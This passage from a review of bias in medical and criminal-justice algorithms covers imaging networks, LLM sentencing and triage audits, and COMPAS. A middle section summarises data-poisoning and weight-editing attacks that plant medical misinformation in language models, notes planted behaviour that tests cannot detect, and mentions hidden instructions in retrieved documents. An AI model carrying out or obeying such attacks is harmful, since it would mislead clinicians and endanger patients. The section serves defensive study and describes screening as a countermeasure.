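The networks did lean that way. Biased data could be the reason, but so could unequal base rates, which can produce this pattern even when a score is calibrated. Young patients are ill less often. The study's other figures fit the base-rate explanation. When the networks classified someone as healthy, they were wrong less often for women than for men, and less often for younger patients than for older ones.

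On the other hand, the true gap could be larger than the measured one, because the labels may contain errors. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had tested whether it worked equally well for every group. If the radiologists had overlooked more illness in Black patients, the archive would also list some sick Black patients as healthy.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tried to separate differences between patients from faults in the network. They resampled the test images to make the groups more alike in age and disease prevalence, which removed part of the gap in error rates. Some of the network's apparent bias therefore comes from differences in who had an X-ray, and a developer who ignores this may try to correct the wrong thing.

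### Race in the image

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, even at hospitals that supplied none of the training images. A network working from the image alone could therefore use race, although radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The researchers also tested whether other information about the patients could explain the networks' success.

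| Basis for predicting race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest or other X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of the alternatives worked nearly as well as the images. The networks still did better than chance when the researchers shrank the X-rays to 4 by 4 pixels, and one ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. Gichoya and colleagues couldn't identify the feature responsible, so a developer would not know what to remove.

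The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race less well, especially on videos from other institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

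A network trained to detect disease can also contain information about race without using it for diagnosis. A common test for this information keeps the trained network fixed and retrains only its last layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues found that this test alone cannot show whether the network uses the information for diagnosis, and recommend combining it with resampled test sets and a closer inspection of what the network has learned.

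Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined networks for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. All the networks encoded considerable information about patients' age, race and sex, and those that encoded more tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The researchers then tried training methods designed to remove demographic shortcuts. These methods reduced the gaps for new patients from the original hospitals without much loss of accuracy.

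The improvement often disappeared at other hospitals. The network that was fairest on the original data was frequently not the fairest elsewhere, and networks with less demographic information tended to do better. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore cannot rely on the developer's fairness results and needs to test the model on its own patients.

### Foundation models and tissue slides

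These studies mostly concern networks trained for a few specific tasks. Developers now often start with a foundation model, a large network that was trained on a broad collection of images and that they can adapt to many tasks. A fault in the foundation model can affect every product built on it.

Early evidence suggested that this approach could increase bias. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared a foundation model with an ordinary network on 127,118 chest X-rays. In 12 comparisons of the features extracted for different sexes and races, the foundation model showed significant differences in ten and the ordinary network in four.

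More recent models combine images with text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that such models missed illness in marginalized groups more often than board-certified radiologists did. In one large archive, the share of sick patients classified as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. As in the 2021 study, groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms, so differences in base rates may again explain part of the gap. Researchers are still studying whether a model merely contains demographic information or also uses it, for example in Kim, Kim and colleagues' *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026).

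Pathology models, which examine images of tissue, have a similar problem to the COVID-19 networks. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, so a slide's appearance can reveal where it came from. If one hospital treats most patients with a rare cancer, a model can learn to associate that hospital's stain with the cancer. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten public foundation models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). All ten strongly reflected the medical centre a slide came from. Biological features outweighed the centre's influence in only one model, and only slightly. The headline of *KI in der Pathologie* (2026), in the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt, states that a sample's origin must not influence its assessment.

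### Deliberately corrupted data

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether poisoning the training data with false records could increase the disparity between groups without noticeably reducing accuracy. They used data on 6,167 people in Broward County, Florida, labeled by whether each person was arrested again within two years.

Adding more false records increased the disparity while reducing accuracy only modestly. People in the disadvantaged group who had no new arrest were more likely to get an unfavourable prediction, and people in the favoured group who had a new arrest were more likely to get a favourable one. False records designed only to reduce accuracy had much less effect on the disparity.

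When the attacker had full knowledge of the model and its training data, the disparity grew steadily as false records were added. An attacker who had only similar data could also increase the disparity, but once false records exceeded about 20%, the results became erratic and accuracy could drop enough to raise suspicion. False records designed for logistic regression also strongly affected some other types of model, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests. In tests with synthetic data, the attack did more damage where the groups already differed more.

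An outsider would find it hard to insert that many false cases into a court's records, but the developer who assembles the training data would not. Solans and colleagues mention that a developer could bias a recidivism tool by selecting its training cases in a discriminatory way. Judging by these experiments, the most useful defence is to compare error rates by group on data the attacker has not touched, since overall accuracy may look normal.

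Much smaller amounts of false material can affect language models. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025). Harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard language tests did not change.

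The 4.8% increase is fairly small, and the study measured harmful advice in general rather than worse advice for a particular group. The unchanged test scores are more worrying, because a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have no warning of the harmful advice.

Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in ordinary use, where harmful answers are presumably rarer. A screen that checks only facts would also miss a model that gave accurate but less thorough advice to some patients.

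Someone with access to a finished model can corrupt it without altering its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. In tests with 1,025 false facts, the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a developer can plant behaviour in some models that no efficient test will detect.

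*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) recommends that developers and health systems test models specifically for misinformation and check their answers against biomedical databases. It also warns that hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note, which screening the training set does not protect against, are often a more pressing danger than corrupted training data for systems that look up documents while answering.

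### Checking a dataset before training

Most of the accidental faults described above were discovered only after someone had trained a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have developed G-AUDIT, which checks the dataset itself for possible shortcuts. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in *npj Digital Medicine* in July. An earlier version, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), screened medical images, and G-AUDIT also works on text and tables.

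ICT&health gives the example of skin images from two clinics, one for patients at high risk of cancer and one for general dermatology. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate the ruler or the camera with cancer, and then fail on a photograph from a patient's phone. A similar problem has already appeared in one model, which produced 40% more false positives when marks drawn on the skin by clinicians were visible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026).

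For a feature to become a shortcut, it has to help predict the label and the model has to be able to recognize it in the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call these properties utility and detectability. Utility is based on mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. G-AUDIT adjusts the result for chance and for how varied the attribute and label are. If two clinics supplied equal numbers of images, and 63% of the lesions were malignant at one and 37% at the other, the clinic attribute would have a utility of about 0.05. To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the image, text or table, then calculates how much information the predictions contain about the attribute's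 true value.

The researchers applied this to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing information. Some of the results were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height and width are unrelated to cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic it came from. The detection model could still recover the original dimensions after the researchers resized every image to the same size.

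To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial marker to the images and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis. They then tested the trained models on images where the relationship was reversed. At the levels of utility found in the real data, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the marker was perfectly visible and always pointed to the wrong answer in the test.

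They also examined 5,201 excerpts from medical records, used to train models that detect stigmatizing language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. That does not rule out disparities by race or sex, since all the gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In a third dataset, with 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a measurement was missing. A missing temperature reading may reflect how staff treated a patient.

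G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes, so it would not find the rulers unless someone had noted which images contained them. An attribute that scores high on both measures may also be a legitimate sign of disease, so Drenkow and colleagues say that experts must interpret the results. A low score does not prove that a model will be fair. Skin colour had no measurable utility in the skin collection, but a model could still perform worse on dark skin if its training data contained few examples.

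Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* (2025) describes AEquity, a tool for detecting and reducing bias in health datasets. Its developers have applied it to chest X-rays.

Neither utility nor detectability measures whether the labels are true, so G-AUDIT could not detect label bias in a set of arrest records.

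## Experiments that change one detail about a defendant or patient

A language model's training text is far too large to check the way G-AUDIT checks a set of skin images, so researchers usually test the finished model instead. They give it the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the defendant's race, and compare the decisions. Economists had already tested human employers this way, by sending out identical résumés under different names.

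A difference within a single pair of cases proves little, because a language model may answer differently when it gets exactly the same text twice. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeated requests, and in 17.9% of those that called for caution with controlled drugs. Suppose a model sentences 100 burglars twice, once as Black and once as white, and the sentence differs in 12 pairs. If repeating the request unchanged would also alter 12 sentences, the number of differences is not evidence of bias. But random changes should favor each race about equally, so if the Black defendant got the harsher sentence in 11 of the 12 pairs, that would be hard to attribute to chance.

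### Dialect, verdicts and sentences

A model can respond to race even when the case does not mention it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used tweets in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. Many of the tweets were translations of each other. The study then described hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was one of these texts, written by the defendant.

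The models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases with the African American English text and 62.1% with the standard one. When the prompt described the defendant as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. Real courts don't decide cases from a single tweet, so these figures are not estimates of real verdicts. The newest of the 12 models was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

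The finding about training has held up better. Developers use people's ratings of answers to make models more helpful and less offensive. Hofmann and colleagues found that this improved what models wrote when asked directly about African Americans, but had no clear effect on their associations with African American English. GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive, while its strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. A test that names the defendant's race could therefore miss bias against the defendant's dialect.

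Newer work shows that indirect cues still matter, at least in lower-stakes tasks. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models rate texts that contained different names, and 18 of them rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive. The models were rating aggression rather than deciding verdicts, but a court or prison might well ask a model to summarize a defendant's messages.

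*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used 1,100 real Chinese court documents. Legal experts helped mark the phrases that gave facts such as a defendant's sex, wealth or household registration (official rural or urban status). The researchers changed these facts one at a time, producing 177,100 versions. For each fact, they left out crimes to which it might be legally relevant, so they did not vary occupation in bribery cases. They then asked 16 models to sentence the defendants and compared the sentences across versions of the same case.

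They tested 96 values of these facts. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about five apparent biases per model, and 14 of the 15 models in the main analysis had significantly more than that. Where a defendant's sex affected the sentence, women generally got shorter sentences, and where registration did, rural defendants tended to get longer ones. Both patterns match earlier research on human decisions. The models whose sentences were closest to the courts' also tended to be more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' habits along with the law.

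None of these models was accurate enough to use for sentencing, since the prison terms they produced differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering. Newer models in the sample were not significantly less biased, but the sample ends in 2025.

### Comparisons with human jurors and judges

A model's bias matters less if people have the same bias or a worse one, but few experiments give models and people the same case. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) reused an eight-page sexual assault trial from a study of human mock jurors and collected 2,304 responses from GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The odds of a guilty verdict from the models were 1.58 times as high for a white defendant as for a Black one. The human jurors had also been harsher towards white defendants, so the models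 reproduced a human pattern, though not the one most critics of these systems expect. The models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of responses, compared with 49% for people.

The results depended on how the question was asked. Across separate trials, dentists were slightly more likely to be found guilty than landscapers. When o1 was shown both versions side by side and had to pick the more likely offender, it consistently picked the landscaper, while Claude mostly refused to choose.

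*Judge AI* (2026) tests the effect of another irrelevant fact, how sympathetic the defendant is. In an earlier experiment with a war crimes appeal, sympathy had influenced judges more than law students, who mostly followed precedent. The paper reports that GPT-4o behaved like the students, and that tests of many other models largely confirmed this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude gave more uniform sentences in two fictional cases than 123 retired judges did. A model can be uniform and still unfair, for example if it adds a year to the sentence of every defendant from one group.

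A model's instructions can matter as much as the defendant's background. For *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models acting as jurors. The political outlook assigned to a juror strongly affected how severely it judged the defendant, and an emotional statement from the defendant could backfire. All these experiments concern verdicts or sentences, so they don't show how a model would treat the young man waiting for a bail decision.

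### Emergency patients with different descriptions

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known medical experiment of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, all nine models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Clinical guidelines did not justify these patterns.

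The direction of the gap depends on the model and the decision. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) also found gaps across combinations of sex and race in emergency triage.

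### Teams of models in emergency triage

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before reaching a decision, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether it also corrects bias. They wrote five versions of a short summary for each of 120 real emergency encounters. The versions differed only in whether they described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or left race out.

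The researchers used five models whose weights anyone can download, and each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then saw other copies' decisions in two rounds of discussion, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers tried four arrangements, in which the copies saw all the others' decisions, saw those of their two neighbours in a ring, saw only those of the previous copy in a chain, or communicated through a central copy. The main decision was a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

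The table compares the Black and White versions. The middle columns count the separate answers, given before any discussion, in which one version was more urgent than the other. The last column gives the average difference in the teams' final decisions across the four arrangements.

| Model | Answers that differed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Final gap, in triage levels |
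|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025–0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039–0.061 |

All the final gaps were in the same direction, with the Black version rated more urgent. The gaps were small. A gap of 0.05 means that, on balance, about one Black version in 20 was rated a level more urgent than its White counterpart. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement three times. The Black version was rated more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and the other three showed no gap. The Hispanic and Asian versions were also usually rated more urgent than the White one.

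No arrangement was reliably safer than the others, and one case shows how discussion can preserve a bias. A 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies put the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3, the same level as for the White version. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level 2, which became the team's decision.

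Wang and colleagues then tried to correct the bias at the final step by telling the model to ignore race or by removing race from the case description it received there. Neither change moved any gap by more than about 0.02 levels, and some gaps grew. By then the copies had given the Black version more urgent levels, so the final step could reproduce the difference without using the patient's race.

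Warning every copy about stereotypes at the start was worse. The gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations, and for Phi-4 the average gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078. The researchers don't establish why, but the warning mentioned race and may have drawn attention to it.

They also had Qwen3 and Mistral write down their reasons. The team's triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 rationales the copies wrote in those cases mentioned race. A doctor reading one patient's explanation would have found ordinary clinical reasoning, so a written rationale is poor evidence that race had no effect.

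One repair gave each copy a different version of the same patient. This reduced the gap between the copies that saw the Black and White versions by 67% to 94% when every copy saw all the others' answers, but often widened it in the chain. A simpler repair was to leave race out of the case from the beginning, which removed the gap by construction with almost no loss of accuracy. That seems the better choice for a plain label like the one in this experiment, but it would not help when a model can infer race from a patient's dialect or other details.

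### Whether greater urgency is a harm

Wang and colleagues call the shift a harm, although patients are usually glad to be seen sooner. Their reason is that emergency departments have limited staff, so moving one patient up the queue makes another wait. Unnecessary tests and admissions also carry risks. The extra intervention in Omar's results is even less clearly a benefit, because it included invasive procedures and psychiatric assessments that nothing in the case called for.

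The shift might instead correct for neglect by human clinicians. Young and Matthews review evidence that White patients in US emergency departments are more likely than others to receive opioids for pain. They also cite a study in which half of the White medical trainees surveyed believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower than the other trainees did. If a hospital's staff underrate Black patients' pain, a model with the opposite tendency could bring the final decision closer to what the patient needs.

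Wang's data offer limited support for this. Hospital records provided a reference triage level for 60 of the cases. Most of the models underestimated urgency more often than they overestimated it, so raising a patient's urgency sometimes corrected a mistake, and four of the five models were slightly more accurate for the Black version. But all five also overestimated urgency more often for the Black version than for the White one. The reference levels may themselves reflect biased human judgements, in which case they can't show what the right level was.

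A deliberate correction would start from a measured shortfall in care and adjust for it by about the same amount. The models made their adjustment for a man with a fever because one word had changed. That is hard to call a correction without evidence on outcomes, such as how often patients in each group get worse while they wait.

### Experiments that found little or no difference

Young and Matthews looked for racial and sex differences in how models treat pain, where evidence of such differences in human care is strong. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, either stating the patient's race and sex or implying them through a name. With 1,386 comparisons, about 69 would look significant by chance at the 5% threshold, so they applied a stricter standard, which no difference met.

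The study provides good evidence about pain ratings. In 237 of 238 comparisons on the clinicians' cases, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. The evidence about opioids is weaker, because in one part of the study they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model, the same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

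In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's or patient's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. To check their method, the researchers also planted artificial disparities in the triage results. The method reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest.

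These results are compatible with Wang's. A gap of 0.05 on a five-level triage scale is about 1% of the range, while a quarter of a point is 2.5% of the pain scale, so a shift of that size could fit within Young and Matthews's limits. The tasks and models also differed, and Vohra and Ravikiran used names to indicate race, while Wang stated it. Large differences by race seem unlikely in the tasks that the two null studies measured precisely, but small ones could still affect many patients if hospitals everywhere used the same model.

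### What the model notices, and where it learned it

Models often recognize a paired test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four profiles that were identical except for one detail and later asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked the four profiles equally, and did so just as reliably when the detail was a hobby, which suggests that they weren't adjusting their answers to appear unbiased. When the researchers hid the comparison among profiles of different quality, the models gave that explanation unprompted only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant racial difference.

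The choice of cue is a harder problem. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and some names have other associations, so Young and Matthews used more than one per group. They cite research with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. A model that passes a test with names may therefore fail one with dialect. The cases are also usually much shorter than a real file. Wang's summary of the man with a fever is a few lines long. A full record would contain far more clinical information to outweigh one word, but also more clues to his race.

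Paired cases can show that a detail affects the decision, but not which training data taught the model to use it. Hofmann and colleagues point to mocking imitations of African American English on the web as a possible source, and suggest that developers filter these out less thoroughly than open racism. That is plausible, but they did not train a model without such text to see whether the bias disappeared. Hu and colleagues found that the sentences some models gave changed with a person's sexual orientation, which Chinese court documents rarely record, so court records are probably not the only source. To identify the source, researchers would have to change the training data and retrain the model, as others have done with small amounts of medical misinformation. That is practical for an X-ray network, but only the developers of the largest language models are likely to have the data and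 computing power to do it for those models.

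## Audits of systems used in criminal justice

Courts and prisons have given people risk scores for years, so an auditor who can obtain those scores and later arrest records can compare them without inventing test cases. ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, did this in 2016 for COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret. That same year, Wisconsin's highest court ruled in State v. Loomis that judges may consult COMPAS at sentencing.

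### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how the journalists built their dataset. They chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large, uses COMPAS mainly to decide on release before trial, and is subject to strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the journalists kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 random cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

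COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The journalists treated any score of 5 or more, which the vendor labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
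| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. The journalists also fitted a regression to test whether other recorded differences explained the higher scores. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and age band with the same number of prior offences, level of charge and later arrest outcome. On the separate score for violent crime, they were 77% more likely. That score was also a poor predictor overall, since only 20% of the people it flagged had a new arrest for a violent crime.

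Most readers learned of these results through a comparison of two defendants in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had shoplifted tools and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The journalists could choose this pair from thousands of defendants, so it proves little. Age probably accounts for much of the difference in scores, because it had the strongest effect of any factor in the regression. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score.

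### The replies

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered ProPublica in July 2016 with a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They argued that ProPublica had divided the errors by the wrong totals. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether he will be arrested again, so the judge needs to know how often people with that score are arrested. In ProPublica's own data, the score if anything understated Black defendants' chance of arrest. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. Among those with a low score, the figures were 35% and 29%.

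Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They used a test from educational measurement to check whether people with the same score had the same outcomes regardless of group, and found no evidence of racial bias. They also objected to merging medium and high scores into one prediction. That choice matters because 58% of the people ProPublica counted as flagged had only a medium score.

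ProPublica's calculations and those of its critics were both roughly correct, and the theorems of Chouldechova and Kleinberg explain how both can be when base rates differ. ProPublica's error rates therefore can't show that the formula is flawed, and the critics' replies establish only that COMPAS treats the groups alike as a predictor of arrest.

### A mistake in the data

All three analyses used a file with an error that nobody noticed until 2019, when Barenstein plotted the people in it by assessment date in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica should have excluded all of these people, but excluded only those with no new arrest.

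The file left out people who had been followed for less than two years, unless they had been arrested again. For example, a man assessed in October 2014 would be included if he was arrested the next summer, but not if he had no new arrest. All 998 people in the file who were assessed after the cut-off date were therefore reoffenders. Removing them lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%.

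| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| New arrest, among people with medium or high scores | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| No new arrest, among people with low scores | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

Correcting the mistake does not change ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rates stay the same, because the mistake affected only people with a new arrest. The false negative rates hardly change, because 62% of the extra reoffenders were rated medium or high, compared with 63% of the others.

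The mistake affects Northpointe's reply more, because the reply relied on measures that change with the base rate. Correcting it raises the share of flagged defendants with no new arrest from 39% to 48%. Base rates for Black and white defendants still differ after the correction, so the theorems still apply. The file became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on fair algorithms, and Barenstein found that researchers had generally used it without changes. Northpointe, its critics and academic researchers had evidently all missed the error, even though the file was public. The data that Northpointe used to build COMPAS are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can check them for errors.

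### How COMPAS compares with untrained people

COMPAS was about as accurate as people recruited online at predicting which defendants would be arrested again. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid paid several hundred people to make this prediction from short descriptions of Broward defendants. The descriptions gave sex, age, the current charge and earlier offences, but not race. Participants were right 62% of the time on average, and their majority vote for each defendant was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time on the same defendants.

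The participants' combined false positive rate was also higher for Black defendants (37%) than for white defendants (27%), although nobody had told them the defendants' race. A regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than 130 questions.

The study's participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and they saw a few neatly presented facts rather than a case file, so the study does not show that judges could do without a score. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and found that people did worse than the algorithms when they got no such feedback, as is normal in court. The result for the two-fact regression is more useful, because it shows that a court can get predictions of this quality without a secret formula.

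### Whether race itself raises a COMPAS score

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used three methods to try to estimate whether a Black defendant would have had a lower score if he had been white and otherwise the same, which error rates cannot show. The first method gives some people in the data more weight than others so that Black defendants and everyone else have a similar mix of traits. The second pairs each Black defendant with a similar person from another group. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into small sets with similar traits and compares scores within each set. Depending on the method, the estimated scores of Black defendants were 12% to 19% higher than those of comparable people from other groups.

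Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that race causes higher scores. Their methods can support that conclusion only if the data include everything else that affects the score and differs between the groups. They write that they held criminal history, socioeconomic status and location constant. But the variables listed in their appendix include sex, year of birth, marital status, language, and legal and custody status, with no count of earlier arrests, no current charge and no income. A Black defendant with five past arrests could therefore count as comparable to a white defendant with none. Black defendants in this county are more likely to have earlier arrests, so some of the 12% to 19% difference probably reflects their arrest records.

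The list of controls also includes the recommended level of supervision, which presumably follows from the score. Holding a consequence of the score constant can hide part of a real difference, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The estimates, 0.12 to 0.19, are also hard to interpret. If they refer to the division into high and low scores, they mean that the chance of a high score is 12 to 19 percentage points greater, not that the score is 12% to 19% higher. The 60,789 rows appear to contain each assessment three times, once each for the reoffending, violence and failure-to-appear scores.

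ProPublica's regression included the number of prior offences, and the odds of a higher score were still 1.6 times as great for Black defendants. But COMPAS does not ask about race, so any remaining effect has to come through other answers. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker partly reconstructed the formula and argued that ProPublica had misjudged how the score depends on age. Once they removed their own estimate of the age effect, the score did not necessarily depend on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history. Anyone with the formula could settle this quickly by listing its inputs.

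Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that a model trained on the data makes the bias worse. They trained a logistic regression to reproduce the high and low COMPAS scores and found a wider racial gap in its output than in the scores. That can happen with almost any model that gives yes-or-no answers. Suppose COMPAS rates 60% of group A and 40% of group B as high risk, and a second model is given only each person's group. It is most accurate when it predicts "high" for everyone in A and "low" for everyone in B, so a gap of 20 points becomes one of 100. Developers should watch for this effect, but the experiment measured how a second model exaggerates the gap in COMPAS scores, so it doesn't show how COMPAS exaggerates the gap in arrest records. The article also attributes 20.58% of the final bias to the model, but that figure is the growth relative to the original gap. As a share of the final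 gap, it is about 17%.

ProPublica's file is an evaluation sample, not the COMPAS training dataset. Confusing the two is the most serious problem with using the file to explain what caused COMPAS's behavior. The file contains people in Broward County whom the finished product had already scored during a two-year period. The vendor developed the formula earlier with other data, which it has not released. The file can therefore show how COMPAS treated people in Broward, but not whether flawed training data or the developer's choices caused that treatment.

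### PATTERN in US federal prisons

The federal prison system publishes much more about its own tool. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Bureau of Prisons to assess every prisoner's risk of reoffending and the Justice Department to review the method each year. The resulting tool, PATTERN, calculates a points score using a fixed formula with weights derived from past cases, as the PSA does. It has separate versions for men and women and for general and violent reoffending.

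A few facts can determine a prisoner's risk level. On the general scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points, being in one's forties adds 14, and a moderate criminal history adds 16. If everything else scores zero, a man under 26 with that history has 51 points and a medium risk, while a man in his forties with the same history has 30 points and a low risk. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk. Programmes also lower the score by up to 12 points on this scale.

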